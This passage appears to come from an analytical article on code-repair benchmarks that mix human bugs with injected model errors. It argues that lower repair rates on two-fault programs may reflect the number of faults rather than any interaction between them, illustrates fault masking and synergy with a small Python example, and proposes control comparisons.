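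The trial therefore doesn't test the premise that people and models introduce different kinds of errors. The paper supports that premise by citing Tambon and colleagues and another study of accidental errors. Granger and colleagues acknowledge that naturally occurring model errors would be more realistic, but they consider collecting enough of them infeasible.

### One fault against two

Granger and colleagues also had a model try to repair the programs. It repaired fewer programs with both kinds of error than programs with only a human bug or only an injected error, and none of the C++ programs with both. They interpret this as a sign that human and model errors interact in ways that make repair harder.

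However, the mixed programs have two faults and the others have one. A program counts as repaired only if it passes every test, so the model has to fix both. Suppose it can fix 30% of human bugs and 30% of injected errors, and fixing one doesn't affect its chance of fixing the other. It would then repair 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the mixed programs. With 15 mixed C++ programs, it would fail on all of them about one time in four, even if the two faults don't interact. The trial has no Java repair results because of problems with the testing environment, so only 30 programs per group remain.

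DebugBench includes programs with several injected errors, which Tian and colleagues made by merging versions that each had one error. The table compares their results on these programs with the results expected if success on each error were independent of success on the others. The single-error success rates used for this estimate are averages over all error types, weighted by the number of programs with each type.

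| Injected errors in the program | GPT-4 repaired | Expected if independent | GPT-3.5 repaired | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | – | 68% | – |
| Two | 71% | 64% | 56% | 46% |
| Three | 59% | 51% | 46% | 31% |
| Four | 56% | 41% | 39% | 21% |

Both models repaired fewer programs as the number of errors rose, but still more than expected if fixing one error were independent of fixing another. One likely reason is that the programs differ in difficulty, and a model that understands a program well enough to fix one error can often fix the next. The models also returned the whole program, so rewriting it correctly would fix every error at once. The mix of error types may differ between the rows, so the expected figures are approximate.

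The closest evidence on programs that contain several human bugs comes from *CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026). Fang and colleagues combined up to three real issues from GitHub projects whose fixes changed shared files. Every bug's own tests had to fail in the combined program, and the human fixes together had to pass them all. They used the same approach for three other types of coding task. They report that every frontier model they tested became less accurate as they combined more problems, and that accuracy fell more steeply than it would if failures were independent.

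Real bugs can therefore be harder to repair in combination, even when none of them was injected. The models and programs were different from those in DebugBench, so the contrast doesn't show that human bugs interact more than injected ones. In a large project, a model may have to find each bug separately, in distant functions, while a whole LeetCode solution fits on one screen.

A single bug can require several edits. *MultiFixer* (2026) cites an analysis of 835 Defects4J bugs in which nearly half needed changes in more than one place, and repair success fell as the number of places rose. A fair comparison should therefore match the number of edits as well as the number of faults.

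### How one fault hides another

Faults can still interact. Granger and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Debroy and Wong, *Insights on Fault Interference for Programs with Multiple Bugs*, which examines two such effects. One fault can hide another, so that a test that fails with one fault alone passes when both are present. Two faults can also combine to fail a test that passes with either alone. *Debugging the Undebuggable* calls these effects masking and synergy. Debroy and Wong observed masking more often, although neither effect dominated under all conditions.

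Two small faults in `count_between` can mask each other:

```python
count = 1                # should be 0
if low < v <= high:      # should be low <= v
```

Test B, `count_between([3, 5, 9], 3, 7)`, should return 2. It returns 3 with only the first fault and 1 with only the second. With both faults it returns 2, so the test passes. A repair agent that corrects only one fault will make this test fail, and may then undo the correction.

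For an example of synergy, suppose `low` is set one too high and the comparison is also `<` instead of `<=`. The call `count_between([4], 3, 7)` returns the correct answer, 1, with either fault alone. With both, the program checks whether 4 is less than 4 and returns 0.

One fault can also hide another while the test still fails. If the program has both the human bug, a failure to handle reversed bounds, and the injected `set()` error, `count_between([3, 3, 5], 7, 3)` returns 0 instead of 3. Fixing only the `set()` error leaves the result at 0, and fixing only the bounds changes it to 2. Neither correct fix makes this test pass by itself, so a score that counts only passing tests doesn't change after either one.

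These effects depend on where the faults are, not on who wrote them. Two faults that affect the same values are more likely to interact than two in unrelated parts of a program. A strong interaction can produce behaviour so unlike that of either fault that Gopinath and colleagues count the combination as a separate fault. A program that contains both a human bug and an injected error may therefore have a fault that is neither of them.

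Masking also complicates the choice of mixed programs. Fang and colleagues discard a combination if one bug hides another from all of its tests, so their benchmark excludes cases of complete masking. *Tricky²* has no such check, so some of its mixed programs may appear to contain only one fault.

### The missing comparisons

To find out whether mixing origins matters, researchers would need programs with two human bugs and programs with two injected errors, as well as mixed ones. Let p and q be the shares of single human bugs and single injected errors that a model repairs. Let k be the factor by which having two faults in one program changes the chance of success, whatever their origin. If origin has no further effect, the expected repair rates are:

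- Two human bugs: k × p²
- Two injected errors: k × q²
- One of each: k × p × q

The last rate is the square root of the product of the other two, whatever the value of k. For example, a model that repairs 36% of programs with two human bugs and 16% of those with two injected errors should repair √(0.36 × 0.16) = 24% of the mixed ones. A drop from 36% to 24% therefore wouldn't be evidence of a special interaction, but a drop to 10% in a large sample would be, if the programs, the distance between the faults and the number of edits were similar in all three groups.

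The corrected programs in *Tricky²* would be a good starting point. Researchers could put the original human bug back into one copy, inject an error into another and combine the two in a third. Injecting a second error into the second copy would produce a version with two injected errors. Programs with two human bugs would be harder to obtain, because the second human mistake has to fit into the same code. Before comparing repair rates, researchers should run the tests on every version to confirm that each fault changes the program's behaviour by itself.
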